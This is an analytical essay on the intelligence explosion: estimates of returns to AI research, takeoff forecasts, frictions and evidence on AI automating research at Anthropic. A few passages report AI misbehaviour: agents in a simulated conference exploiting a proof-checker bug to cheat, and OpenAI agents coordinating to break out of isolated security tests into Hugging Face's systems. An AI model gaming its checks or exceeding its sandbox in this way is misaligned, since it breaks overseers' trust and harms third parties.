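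Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, estimated r for three areas of AI research. According to Chan and colleagues, the central estimates lie between 1.2 and 1.9, but the 90 per cent intervals are wide, at 0.7 to 2.1, 0.4 to 2.7, and 1.1 to 3.2. Only the last lies entirely above 1. According to an automatically generated summary of the work on the Effective Altruism Forum, another estimate, based on AI companies' own inputs, drops below 1 when adjusted for limited computing power for experiments.

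These intervals cover statistical error but not problems with the data. Ho and Whitfill counted the people who had published papers in a field. If the field is defined too narrowly, the count misses people in neighbouring fields who also contributed. Computing power grew rapidly over the same years as the research workforce, so some of the gains that the estimates credit to better ideas may have come from more chips. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, brings large gains with a lot of computing power and fairly small ones with less. If much of software progress depends on computing power in this way, r would be lower on fixed hardware than the historical estimates.

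Other omissions push the estimate up. Most estimates cover only pre-training, the first and largest stage of training a model, and leave out later improvements such as fine-tuning and tools that help a model carry out long tasks. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), by Cunningham and colleagues, lists future work on measuring returns when some research inputs are not growing at steady rates. An intelligence explosion would create this situation, and AI has no historical example of it to measure.

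### What counts as twice as good

A is also hard to measure. If a software improvement halves the computation needed to run an AI, the same hardware can run twice as many copies, and L doubles, as in the model. But many improvements make an AI more capable instead of reducing the computation it needs. To include these in the equation, someone has to decide how many additional copies of the old system would be as useful as one copy of the new one.

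Chan and colleagues assume that the effective number of researchers rises in proportion to training efficiency, an assumption they call "potentially questionable". Existing estimates of r use training efficiency, but the number of copies a company can afford depends on the efficiency of running a model. Nobody knows how similar r is under the two measures.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) objects that in the standard model enough novices can always outdo a top researcher. It splits the feedback into an efficiency part and a capability part. This matters for superintelligence because a model that turns all progress into a larger headcount, like the copying argument, can't show when AI would surpass the best human researchers, and it may underestimate the value of gains in capability.

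### Davidson and Houlden's forecast

Davidson and Houlden tried to turn all this into a forecast. They start from Epoch AI's figure of 1.4 and adjust it five times:

| Step | r after the step |
|---|---|
| Starting estimate, from computer vision | 1.4 |
| Count gains in capability as additional researchers | 2.8 |
| Add improvements made after pre-training | 4 |
| Allow for no growth in computing power for experiments | 3 |
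| Allow for no larger hardware on which to find new algorithms | 1.7 |
| Allow for returns getting worse by about 2030 | 1.2 |

The adjustments are much larger than the gap between the final figure and 1. The first doubles r, based on small machine-learning experiments and studies of human productivity. Without it, the final figure would be 0.6, and progress would slow down after full automation. Davidson and Houlden account for this with a wide range, from 0.4 to 3.6, with 1.2 in the middle. They estimate a probability of about 60 per cent that progress would accelerate. That estimate follows directly from the range they chose, and a slightly lower range would have put it below 50 per cent.

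Their r also differs from λ/β, because their model divides research input between labour and computing power for experiments. In their median case, labour has an exponent of 0.5, which makes their r half of λ/β. This is one reason estimates of r from different papers are hard to compare. Their model also assumes that additional labour can partly make up for a shortage of computing power. Whitfill and Wu (2025) examined this assumption in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, using data from four AI companies.

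The forecast begins when an AI company replaces each of its human researchers with 30 equally capable AIs, each thinking 30 times as fast. Research labour rises 900-fold, but progress speeds up much less. In a simple version of the equation, having 30 times as many researchers makes software progress only 2.8 times as fast, because researchers duplicate work and computing power is limited. Thinking 30 times as fast avoids the duplication and gives another factor of 5.5, for a total of about 15. The forecast's final estimate, which also draws on surveys of AI researchers, is an initial speed-up of between 2 and 32, with a median of 8.

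The last main input is how far software can improve before it reaches its limits. Davidson and Houlden assume between 6 and 16 further tenfold gains in efficiency, which is equivalent to 6 to 16 years of AI progress at recent rates. In the model, r falls by the same amount with each doubling until it reaches zero at the limit. They then ran the model many times with values drawn at random from these ranges:

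| AI progress at recent rates | Within one year | Within four months |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years | About 60% | About 40% |
| At least 10 years | About 20% | About 10% |

These years measure total AI progress, which normally comes from both better software and more computing power, but in this forecast it comes from software alone. Davidson and Houlden assume that software has recently accounted for half of the total, so three years of AI progress requires six years' worth of software progress. They hold computing power constant, which makes the forecast conservative, since companies would probably keep adding chips.

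Most of the compression in the median case comes from the initial jump. An eightfold speed-up in software that lasted for a year would bring four years of total progress even if it never accelerated further. Someone who doubts that r is above 1 could therefore still expect several years of progress in one, if they accept the initial jump. The feedback loop adds little because, with r at 1.2 and the other values at their medians, each doubling is at first only about 3 per cent shorter than the last. After a sixth of the doublings needed to reach the limit, r has fallen to 1 and progress starts to slow. The most dramatic outcomes need both a high r and a distant limit.

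To get from years of progress to superintelligence, Davidson and Houlden use a rough guess by the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt about what six years of progress, a million-fold increase in effective compute, would do. It might turn 30,000 AIs at the level of top experts, each thinking at 30 times human speed, into 30 million that think at 120 times human speed. The gap in ability between each of these AIs and a top expert would be about three times the gap between a top expert and a median one. That would be superintelligence at AI research, and perhaps in much else.

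Davidson and Houlden describe the model as a back-of-the-envelope calculation and say they don't put much faith in the specific numbers. The distance to the limits of software is especially uncertain. In the comments on *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* on the forum LessWrong, one of the two accepted that its range should be much wider, which would make very dramatic explosions more likely. Other forecasters expect either a faster explosion or a shorter one. Davidson and Houlden give only about a 20 per cent chance to an explosion faster than the median forecast in *AI 2027*, a scenario by Kokotajlo and colleagues. Erdil and Barnett doubt that an explosion would last beyond a single tenfold gain in the efficiency of algorithms.

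### Feedback from outside software

Progress could still accelerate if r for software is below 1, because progress in one field can speed up research in another. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models several areas of research at once. They form a technological loop in which, for example, better software helps to design better chips, which help to run more AI researchers. There is also an economic loop, in which higher output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if the two loops together are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns, even if neither is strong enough alone.

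In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, automating all software research and just 5 per cent of the work in other sectors leads to a singularity within six years. The paper also finds that tasks which are hard to automate do not prevent this if automation spreads fast enough. The six years are best read as the time by which the model stops being realistic, for the same reasons as in the software-only case. The result also depends on hardware and output growing quickly.

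Forethought's *Once AI research is automated will AI progress accelerate* puts the chance that the software loop alone would sustain acceleration at roughly 50 per cent, compared with about 65 per cent for chip technology and about 80 per cent for chip production. The two chip loops are slower, though, so an explosion that relied on them would take longer to develop.

### From 72 years to less than six months

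*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) applies similar reasoning directly to the step from AGI to superintelligence. In place of r, it uses a "recursive reproduction number", which is the strength of the feedback divided by the rate at which research gets harder, much as r is λ divided by β. The paper also takes into account that only some of the gains from AI research survive testing, training and deployment, and that these reach the next system after a delay. When the reproduction number is above 1, each small improvement leads to a larger one in the next cycle.

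His five scenarios differ only in the strength of the feedback, which he calls the recursive gain:

| Scenario | Recursive gain | Years until AGI | Years until superintelligence | Years between them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 0 | 24.0 | 96.0 | 72.0 |
| Smooth scaling | 0.5 | 21.4 | 74.1 | 52.8 |
| Weak supercriticality | 3 | 12.9 | 24.7 | 11.8 |
| Transient takeoff | 6 | 8.4 | 11.1 | 2.7 |
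| Rapid transition | 15 | 4.5 | 5.0 | 0.45 |

The model's fixed assumptions explain why the interval between AGI and superintelligence is so long before feedback is added. Burtsev puts today's AI at 0 on a scale of capability and the limit of current methods at 1, with AGI at 0.5 and superintelligence at 0.8. Research productivity is proportional to the square of the remaining distance to the limit, so without feedback, research is a quarter as productive at AGI as it is today, and a twenty-fifth as productive at superintelligence. Burtsev set the overall pace so that AGI would arrive in 2050 without feedback, roughly in line with surveys of experts. At that pace, superintelligence takes another 72 years.

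There is no evidence for putting superintelligence at 0.8 instead of a nearby value, and the result is very sensitive to this choice. Under the same formula, a value of 0.7 shortens the interval without feedback to 32 years, and 0.9 lengthens it to 192 years.

The short interval at the other end of the table comes from a very strong assumption about feedback. In Burtsev's formulas, an AI at the AGI threshold eventually makes research about 3.6 times as productive as it would be without feedback if the gain is 3, and about 650 times as productive if the gain is 15. Davidson and Houlden's highest value for the speed-up from replacing every human researcher is 32, although the two models don't measure quite the same thing.

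In the rapid scenario, superintelligence arrives 0.45 years after AGI, but Burtsev assumes that an improvement takes half a year to feed back into research. AGI-level systems therefore have no time to contribute, and all of the feedback comes from AIs below the AGI threshold. The scenario still involves recursive self-improvement, but it doesn't show an AGI building a superintelligence.

Burtsev says his scenarios are not forecasts and that there are no direct estimates of the recursive gain, of how fast research gets harder, or of how quickly AI research becomes able to pass its gains on. The table is still useful for comparing the scenarios. Going from no feedback to the strongest feedback brings AGI forward by about 20 years and superintelligence by about 91, because the effect builds up over the whole path. Two people who nearly agree on when AGI will arrive could therefore still disagree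 by decades about when superintelligence will.

He also models several research groups that learn from each other. Each group can have a reproduction number below 1 while the network's is above 1, because an advance at one laboratory improves the tools of the others and some of the benefit returns to the first. In his illustration, three open groups go from AGI to superintelligence in 2.8 years, compared with 6.1 years for three secretive ones, even though the open groups put in 20 per cent less research effort. An estimate of r from one company's data could therefore miss part of the feedback.

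Fast progress is not good evidence that the threshold has been crossed, because more money, chips or human researchers can speed up AI progress without strengthening the feedback. A system that has just crossed the threshold may also improve so slowly at first that its progress looks ordinary. Burtsev argues that to tell whether the threshold has been crossed, researchers would have to measure how much each generation of AI adds to the research behind the next one, and how much harder that research has become.

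## What could slow the step

In the growth equation, AI research depends only on labour. Real research also needs computers for experiments, data to learn from, reliable ways to judge results, and time. A shortage of any of these could slow the feedback loop further than the diminishing returns already in the equation.

Some frictions would only lengthen the step from AGI to superintelligence. If every round of improvement takes twice as long but achieves just as much, AI reaches the same level later. Other frictions could stop the feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI research. If research comes to depend on something that AI can't improve, each advance adds less to the next one and the acceleration ends. AI could still get better after that, but only as fast as people supply more chips, money and data.

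*Lossy self-improvement*, a 2026 Interconnects essay by the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, argues that frictions will prevent a fast takeoff. Lambert says recursive self-improvement requires that models can keep improving themselves, that each model brings bigger improvements than the last, and that the process doesn't lose efficiency as it runs. He expects AI to become central to its own development, but he also expects growing losses from repetition and complexity, which would make progress closer to linear than exponential. He doesn't estimate the size of these losses, so his conclusion depends on how serious each friction is.

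### Computing power for experiments

AI researchers test many of their ideas by training models, which takes a lot of computing power. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites an estimate that OpenAI spent only 10 per cent of its research computing power in 2024 on final training runs, and the other 90 per cent on experiments and other training that did not directly produce a released model. If AI multiplies the number of researchers but not the number of chips, most of the new researchers may have to wait to run their experiments.

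How much this matters depends on whether extra thinking can replace experiments. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution. If it is above 1, enough labour can make up for a shortage of computing power. If it is below 1, the shortage sets a ceiling that no amount of labour can break through. Suppose, for illustration, that labour and computing power start out equally important, and a company gets far more labour but no more computing power:

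| Elasticity of substitution | Research effort with 100 times the labour | Research effort with a million times the labour |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 30 times | 250,000 times |
| 1 | 10 times | 1,000 times |
| 0.5 | Just under 2 times | Just under 2 times |

In the last row, a software-only loop would soon stop, because additional AI researchers would contribute almost nothing.

Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate the elasticity from how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek divided their resources between computing power and labour from 2014 to 2024. When computing power gets cheaper relative to wages, a company that can easily replace labour with it will buy much more of it per employee. If the relative price of computing power halved, for example, a company with an elasticity of 2 would use four times as much per employee, while one with an elasticity of zero would use the same amount.

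Whitfill and Wu used 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, and got opposite results depending on how they measured the computing input. When they used computing power itself, they estimated an elasticity of 2.58, which means that labour can replace it easily. The estimate fell to −0.10 when they used the number of experiments each company could run at close to the size of its largest models. A negative elasticity is impossible in their model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and an elasticity of zero would mean that labour can't replace large experiments at all.

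Because models grew so quickly, the same history can support either the view that computing power is a good substitute for labour or the view that it isn't. Computing power became much cheaper relative to wages, and companies used more of it per employee, as they would if it were a good substitute. But each large experiment became more expensive relative to wages, because it needed so much more computing power. Companies paid for these experiments anyway, which suggests that they had no good alternative.

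Both estimates stayed on the same side of 1, the value that separates substitutes from complements, when Whitfill and Wu used only DeepMind's data or left out 2024. When they calculated the price of computing power differently, though, the first estimate fell from 2.58 to 0.89. They describe the results as qualitatively similar, but this change moved the estimate to just below 1.

The data on experiments are also weak. Whitfill and Wu relied on a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research computing power as on training in 2024, and they applied that ratio to every company in every year. They warn that their second estimate could be badly wrong if the ratio has changed a lot over time. The ratio is also hard to reconcile with the estimate that 90 per cent went on experiments and other unreleased work. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* calls their findings inconclusive,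 which seems right.

Better algorithms wouldn't necessarily let researchers run more large experiments. They make experiments more efficient, but they do the same for the training of the largest models, so researchers who need experiments near that scale still can't run more of them. Learning from smaller experiments is more promising. If researchers could reliably predict full-scale results from experiments a thousandth of the size, the same chips would provide a thousand times as many useful experiments. Chan and colleagues note that some extrapolation from very small scales is already possible, but that small experiments may reveal less as the largest models grow. A single improvement in extrapolation would increase the number of useful experiments only once, so AI would have to keep getting better at extrapolating to sustain the feedback loop of AI improving AI.

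### Tasks that AI can't do

If AI instantly completes 90 days of work on a 100-day research project, people still need 10 days for the rest, so the project goes only ten times as fast. Computer scientists call this limit Amdahl's law. If AI does its share ten times as fast instead of instantly, the project takes 19 days, a speed-up of only about fivefold.

The limit rises as AI takes over more of the work. Automating 99 per cent of it allows a 100-fold speed-up, and automating 99.9 per cent allows a 1,000-fold one. Progress can therefore keep accelerating even if people always do some of the research, as long as their share shrinks fast enough.

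In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Karthik Tadepalli models how fast AI must improve to outweigh the increasing difficulty of research. In his model, the range of tasks that AI can do and its efficiency at those tasks must both grow quickly enough, because neither can make up for the other. More efficient AI helps little if people still do a large fixed share of the tasks, and automating more tasks without making AI more efficient spreads the same computing power more thinly.

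The model allows larger gains than the 100-day example because extra work on some tasks can partly make up for too little work on others. With Tadepalli's chosen elasticity of 0.61, automating 90 per cent of tasks could multiply research capacity by up to about 370, instead of by ten.

To estimate how quickly the human share is shrinking, Tadepalli used data from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. METR measures how long skilled people take to do the software and research tasks that a model completes successfully half the time, and this length has doubled every four to seven months. He calculated a return of 3.45 for the range of tasks from this trend, and a return of 1.07 for efficiency from separate data. A software-driven explosion requires both returns to be above 1, but both 95 per cent intervals extend well below 1. An explosion occurred in 49 per cent of his simulations,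 and efficiency was the tighter constraint in 80 per cent of them.

Based on these figures, slow gains in efficiency are more likely to stop the loop than tasks that people still have to do. But AI might learn to complete longer and longer programming tasks well before it learns to choose good research questions. Chan and colleagues say there are no empirical data on which tasks will remain hard to automate.

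The loop could also start and then stop, which *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* calls a "growth spurt". Suppose training a model involves two processes that use equal amounts of computing power, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI eliminates the computing power that process needs, training becomes only twice as efficient. Some processes also have little room for improvement. For example, a program that already uses half of a chip's capacity can at most double its efficiency. AI would probably bring the largest gains first where results are easy to check, such as in running existing models more efficiently. An early burst of progress would therefore be weak evidence that new model designs will improve at the same rate.

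Lambert sees a related limit on parallel work. He says a researcher can get a lot out of three or four AI agents, but few people can make good use of 30 or 40, and hardly anyone could think of 300 or 400 tasks for them every day. AI could take over this management, but Lambert expects AI managers to have the same problem, partly because similar models tend to come up with similar solutions. He also recalls that during his doctorate people were excited about AutoML, a field that aimed to automate the search for better model designs, but it never changed his job. Today's agents can do far more than AutoML could, so the comparison is a reason for caution but doesn't help much in predicting their effects.

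### Data beyond mathematics and code

Language models first learn from enormous amounts of human writing. Chan and colleagues cite a projection that after 2028, internet data will grow too slowly to support even the current rate of progress. AI can produce more text, but training on it carelessly can make later models worse, which researchers call model collapse. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) cites earlier work which found that even a very small proportion of AI-generated data can trigger this collapse.

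Checking the data before training on it makes a large difference. In mathematics and programming, an AI can attempt many problems, keep the solutions that pass a test, and learn from those. AI research has some of the same advantage, because an agent can change a training method and measure whether the result improves. A data shortage is therefore less likely to stop AI from improving at AI research than from mastering fields such as law or biology, where good feedback is slower or more expensive.

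*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* models the narrow abilities that improve algorithms separately from the broad abilities that matter to the rest of the economy. The narrow abilities could accelerate while the broad ones did not. AI would then be improving itself, but the result would be a superhuman AI researcher that was still mediocre at many other things, and so not a superintelligence.

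Some people think missing data would slow AI research too. Tom Reed, a former researcher at the AI policy organisation GovAI, told Transformer that much of the necessary knowledge exists only in people's heads or depends on studies that nobody has done. He thinks that even if every employee of the chip manufacturer TSMC wore a camera and explained their work aloud, an AI developer would need months of recordings, and its first attempt to learn from them would fail. Peter McIntyre, whose company builds training environments for AI laboratories, says a shortage of top experts already limits how fast the company can work.

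Tom Davidson of Forethought replies that people learn from a tiny fraction of the data that AI needs, so much more efficient learning must be possible. He expects automated researchers to work out fairly quickly how to achieve it. But self-driving cars are a discouraging precedent. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor point out that these cars have taken decades to develop because safety and practical problems limit how quickly each version can learn on the road.

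Money will probably help, and AI companies already spend billions of dollars a year on outside data. But Reed expects these problems to delay a takeoff by several years, though not to prevent it.

### Judging whether an AI has improved

Researchers still have no way to measure general intelligence above the human level. Genewein and colleagues call this the evaluation problem and warn that a self-improving AI might stall or get better at exploiting flaws in the tests it has.

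Existing systems show some signs of stalling. Zhang and colleagues review experiments with Self-Refine, a method in which a model criticises and rewrites its own answers, and report that the gains level off after a few rounds. Without outside feedback, models often fail to correct their reasoning and can make it worse. The Darwin Gödel Machine, a more recent system that rewrites its own code, still relies on tests that people designed. Some of these results are from 2023 and 2024, and current models may be better at checking themselves.

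Genewein and colleagues also describe an experiment from 2026 in which improvement went in the wrong direction. A group of AI agents took part in a simulated mathematics conference, where they had to prove increasingly difficult conjectures. One agent found a bug in the proof-checking software that let it replace a conjecture with a trivial problem, and the trick spread through the group. Some agents objected, tried to alert the organisers and eventually staged a boycott. The researchers who ran the experiment believe these agents could have contained the cheating if they had been able to punish it or get people to intervene.

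A test can also be too narrow, even if it has no bugs. Lambert notes that AI agents can already reduce a model's prediction error on a set of test data, but a lower error doesn't always make the model more useful. He estimates that more than 90 per cent of the challenge in the later stages of training is getting the last 1 to 3 per cent of performance, especially while preserving the model's other abilities.

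The feedback loop may not need a test of general intelligence, though. A developer can check whether a new algorithm trains an equally good model with less computing power, and this comparison is no harder when an AI invented the algorithm. Gains in ability are harder to evaluate. Genewein and colleagues suggest that AI could help write new tests, or that developers could judge systems by their contribution to scientific progress. The second measure would be harder to outgrow, but its results would arrive slowly and be hard to interpret. AI might then improve quickly at whatever people could measure and much more slowly at everything else.

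### The abstraction barrier

Alexander Lerchner, a co-author of the Google DeepMind study, has proposed that AI systems may be unable to go beyond the concepts they learn from people. As Genewein and colleagues summarise his argument, computation manipulates symbols, but someone has to connect those symbols to the physical world, and only an agent with experiences can do this. On this view, an AI could combine existing concepts with superhuman speed and memory and still never discover a fundamentally new one.

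In one thought experiment, a developer trains a modern language model on as much text as today's models use, but the text contains only scientific knowledge from before Isaac Newton. It seems very unlikely that the model could work out general relativity without calculus or the concept of universal gravitation.

A person who had read the same books would almost certainly fail too. Getting from Newton to general relativity took many scientists more than two centuries, as well as new observations and mathematics. The thought experiment is therefore better evidence that such advances need new data and a lot of research than that computation is limited. AI systems have also found new algorithms and mathematical constructions, although Lerchner could answer that these only rearrange concepts people already had. Researchers have no agreed way to identify a fundamentally new concept, so it is unclear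 what result would settle the matter.

If Lerchner is right, self-improvement could still make AI faster and cheaper, but each system might plateau near the human level. If AI can form new concepts but has to test them against the physical world, the barrier would slow progress but not cap it. Genewein and colleagues note that intelligence might then grow only as fast as experimental science allows.

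### Training runs, laboratories and chip factories

Some parts of research take a long time no matter how intelligent the researcher is. Chan and colleagues report that training a leading model can take three months or more. In their example of an intelligence explosion, the third doubling of software efficiency takes about 2.6 months, and the ninth takes about two weeks. If every doubling required a new three-month training run, progress would stop accelerating by the third one, although it would still be faster than it is today.

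Developers could avoid some of this delay by repeatedly improving a model after its main training, or by achieving more with each training run. More efficient algorithms could also shorten the runs, but a company that uses an efficiency gain to finish sooner can't also use it to train a more capable model. Chan and colleagues say it is unclear how far these approaches can go, and that there is no direct evidence on how much slow processes would slow an intelligence explosion.

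The software loop can run on existing chips. But if experiments turn out to need more computing power, building the factories to supply it could take years, and better AI can't shorten every step of that work. More chips may also bring smaller gains than expected. Genewein and colleagues point out that as models grow, moving data between thousands of chips can take more time than the calculations themselves.

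Physical delays are even longer in some other sciences. Chemical reactions take a fixed time, and biological organisms are too complex to simulate accurately over long periods. Transformer notes that an AI might have to wait 60 years to find out which medicines slow ageing. These delays would do more to limit what a superintelligence could achieve in its first years than to prevent AI from becoming superintelligent.

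### Deliberate slowdown

Companies and governments could also slow AI down on purpose, for example after an accident or in response to public opposition. Chan and colleagues describe how, in July 2026, OpenAI agents that were supposed to be working on isolated security tests coordinated and broke into the AI company Hugging Face's systems. Axios reported in August that OpenAI had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks. Anthropic said the same month that it had paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. In September OpenAI again paused training of its most capable models, and the Associated Press reported that the company would resume only when confident in additional safeguards.

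A two-week pause makes almost no difference to a step that takes several years. Late in a rapid intelligence explosion, it could postpone a whole doubling of software efficiency, which might give people time to test a system. But a pause doesn't change the returns to research, so the feedback loop would resume afterwards. To stop it, a government would need a lasting limit on AI research or on the computing power available for it.

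Competition makes such limits hard to maintain. Genewein and colleagues argue that a country that slows down alone may fear falling behind economically and militarily, and that developers may move to places with weaker rules. They call coordinated international regulation elusive and "perhaps unrealistic". Chan and colleagues still recommend preparing for such regulation by developing ways to verify agreements and to pause particular kinds of AI research in data centres.

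### Large groups of human-level AIs

Even if no single AI ever surpassed the best human experts, a large enough group of human-level AIs might. Genewein and colleagues cite a rough estimate that the number of AIs developers can run could grow about 25-fold each year, which would turn a thousand into more than 15 million in just over three years. Such a group would escape some of the frictions, but not all of them:

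| Friction | What a larger group could do | What would still limit it |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power for experiments | Choose and design experiments more carefully | All the members share the same chips |
| Manual tasks | Finish the automated tasks sooner | A task that no member can do still needs a person |
| Data | Gather experience in many places and share it | Some knowledge comes only from experts or new studies |
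| Evaluation | Check each other's work | Copies may share the same blind spots |
| Abstraction barrier | Explore many more combinations of known concepts | No member can supply a fundamentally new concept |
| Physical delays | Run more experiments at once, given enough laboratories | Each experiment takes as long as before |
| Deliberate slowdown | Nothing, if it stays under its developer's control | The developer or a government can shut down all the copies |

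A large group of AIs would avoid the abstraction barrier more easily than the other sources of friction, because many important problems can be solved with existing concepts. A shortage of computing power would be harder to avoid, and adding AIs could make it worse, because each one uses chips that could otherwise run experiments.

The group would also do better on some problems than on others. Genewein and colleagues observe that today's groups of AI agents gain mostly from working in parallel. Unless they learn to specialise as people do, a million agents might be superhuman at searching for security flaws in software, where each can examine a different piece of code, but no better than a small team at a problem that depends on one good idea.

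## What AI companies' own research shows so far

AI companies now use AI for much of their own research, so their records are an early test of the argument for an intelligence explosion. There is good evidence that AI does a growing share of the work. Since November 2026 there has also been some evidence from one company that AI is improving faster as a result. No measurement yet shows that each improvement leads to a larger one.

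Most of the figures come from Anthropic, which decided what to measure and what to publish.

### How much of the research AI does

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced an R&D Automation Index in September 2026. It uses Epoch AI's scale, which runs from AL0, where AI plays no part in a task, to AL5, where AI does the whole task alone. At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4, which Anthropic calls "leads", AI completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude led less than 1 per cent of Anthropic's AI research and development in February 2026 and 26 per cent in August. More than 90 per cent of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5.

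*Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), an article by the Chinese technology outlet IT之家, explains how Anthropic built the index. The company sampled work records, Slack messages and other documents from July 2026 and listed about 15,000 tasks involved in developing models. It sorted these into a hierarchy of 542 categories, 378 of them at the most detailed level. Claude then investigated how people and AI carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude model assigned the automation level.

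Claude was grading its own contribution, and a separate copy of Claude may make the same mistakes. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* notes that Anthropic acknowledges this risk and the lack of a standard method that other companies could use.

The index also doesn't measure how much sooner the research gets done. Some of the work that Claude leads may not have been done otherwise. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* gives an example from April 2026, when Claude made more than 800 fixes that greatly reduced one type of software error. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to do this, but without Claude, the company would probably have left most of those errors unfixed.

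In May 2026 Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code that Anthropic merged into its main codebase, up from the low single digits before February 2025. Anthropic's leaders put the share at 90 per cent or more when they include scripts and experimental code that never get merged. These figures don't show how difficult or useful the code was, or who decided what to build.

The typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic says this figure "almost certainly" overstates the productivity gain, because it counts lines of code without accounting for their quality. Thomas Kwa of METR calculated that if the new code were as good and as concise as the old, coding agents alone would have more than doubled a researcher's output under standard economic models (Kwa, 2026). Some of his colleagues disagree with his assumptions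 and conclusion.

### Fixed goals and open-ended research

AI has improved fastest at research tasks where someone else sets the goal and a program can check the result. Anthropic gives each new Claude model some code that trains a small AI model, and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while passing the same tests. Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to make it four times as fast.

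The 52-fold figure depends heavily on how inefficient the original code was. Anthropic's engineers have presumably already removed most of the obvious waste from their own training code, so the figure does not mean that Anthropic can train its real models 52 times as fast. The comparison between models is more informative, because all the models started from the same code.

Anthropic has also tested Claude on the more open-ended problem of how well a weaker AI model can supervise a stronger one. Two researchers spent about a week on it and closed roughly 23 per cent of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and that of a strong model trained on correct answers. A group of Claude agents closed 97 per cent in 800 combined hours of work, using about $18,000 of computing power. The agents designed every experiment themselves, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring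 rules. The result did not carry over cleanly to full-scale models.

It is harder to test whether AI can decide what to do next when nobody has set a precise goal. Anthropic took 129 moments when one of its researchers made an unhelpful detour and asked Claude models what they would have done instead. Another Claude, which could see how the session turned out, judged the answers. It preferred the model's suggestion to the researcher's choice in 51 per cent of cases for Anthropic's best model of November 2025, and in 64 per cent for Mythos Preview.

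The researchers had done badly in these cases, so they were unusually easy to beat. In another 127 cases, where the researcher's next step was already strong, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20 per cent of the time. Claude may already be useful for catching a researcher's mistakes, but these results don't suggest that it could replace a good researcher's judgement.

Independent evidence from July 2026 is consistent with these findings. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.8 agents research questions from unpublished papers written for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the original authors rejected both results. A test of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the papers had a similar outcome. Two case studies are too few to establish how often agents fail, and Anthropic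 and OpenAI have since released stronger models.

OpenAI said in September 2026 that it had reached its goal of building an "automated research intern", which it defined as a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Chan and colleagues cite the claim as evidence of how quickly AI is automating research. But OpenAI judged the result by its own measurements, and people still set its research priorities. Help Net Security also reported that more than half of the agents' successful four- to eight-hour tasks had needed human intervention, so the agents can save researchers a lot of time but can't run a laboratory on their own.

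### Whether AI is improving faster

The best evidence that AI research has sped up comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's researchers spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data, including test results for unreleased models, and interviewed about 15 employees. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not be surprised if the true multiple were closer to 1.3 or 3.

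Their main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. The size of the acceleration depends on which models they include and how they analyse the scores. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) compares METR's estimate with one in the system card for Claude Haiku 5.5, the document that Anthropic published about that model's abilities and risks. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, gives the range of METR's results:

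| Basis of the estimate | Pace of improvement compared with before |
|---|---|
| Haiku 5.5 system card, without the newest unreleased models | 1.7 times |
| METR's estimate, including those models | 1.9 times (95 per cent interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| METR's estimate, including other companies' models | 1.4 times |
| Range across METR's different methods | 1.1 to 2.9 times |

The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that someone who looked only at public models could reasonably have seen a single jump with Claude Mythos and otherwise no change in the rate of progress. If so, outsiders, who can't see unreleased models, may not be able to detect an acceleration until months after it begins.

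METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the change. It tentatively attributes about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to AI, but thinks other causes probably played a large role in late 2025. Anthropic's staff told METR that AI mostly speeds up research by assisting people and has made few fully autonomous contributions so far.

The employees reported much larger gains. Those who used Anthropic's most capable internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR treated these informal polls as very weak evidence. Earlier in the year, METR (2026) had criticised Anthropic for relying on a staff survey with a small sample and coarse questions, and noted that people struggle to answer such surveys accurately. Even if every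 employee were 12 times as productive, the company's models would not improve 12 times as fast.

METR's estimate could be too high, because benchmarks favour tasks whose answers are easy to check and because Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. It could also be too low, since some growth rates appear to have risen further in recent months. Outsiders can't easily judge which is more likely, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. In a reply quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and that publishing the details could show other companies how to go faster. He also promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis.

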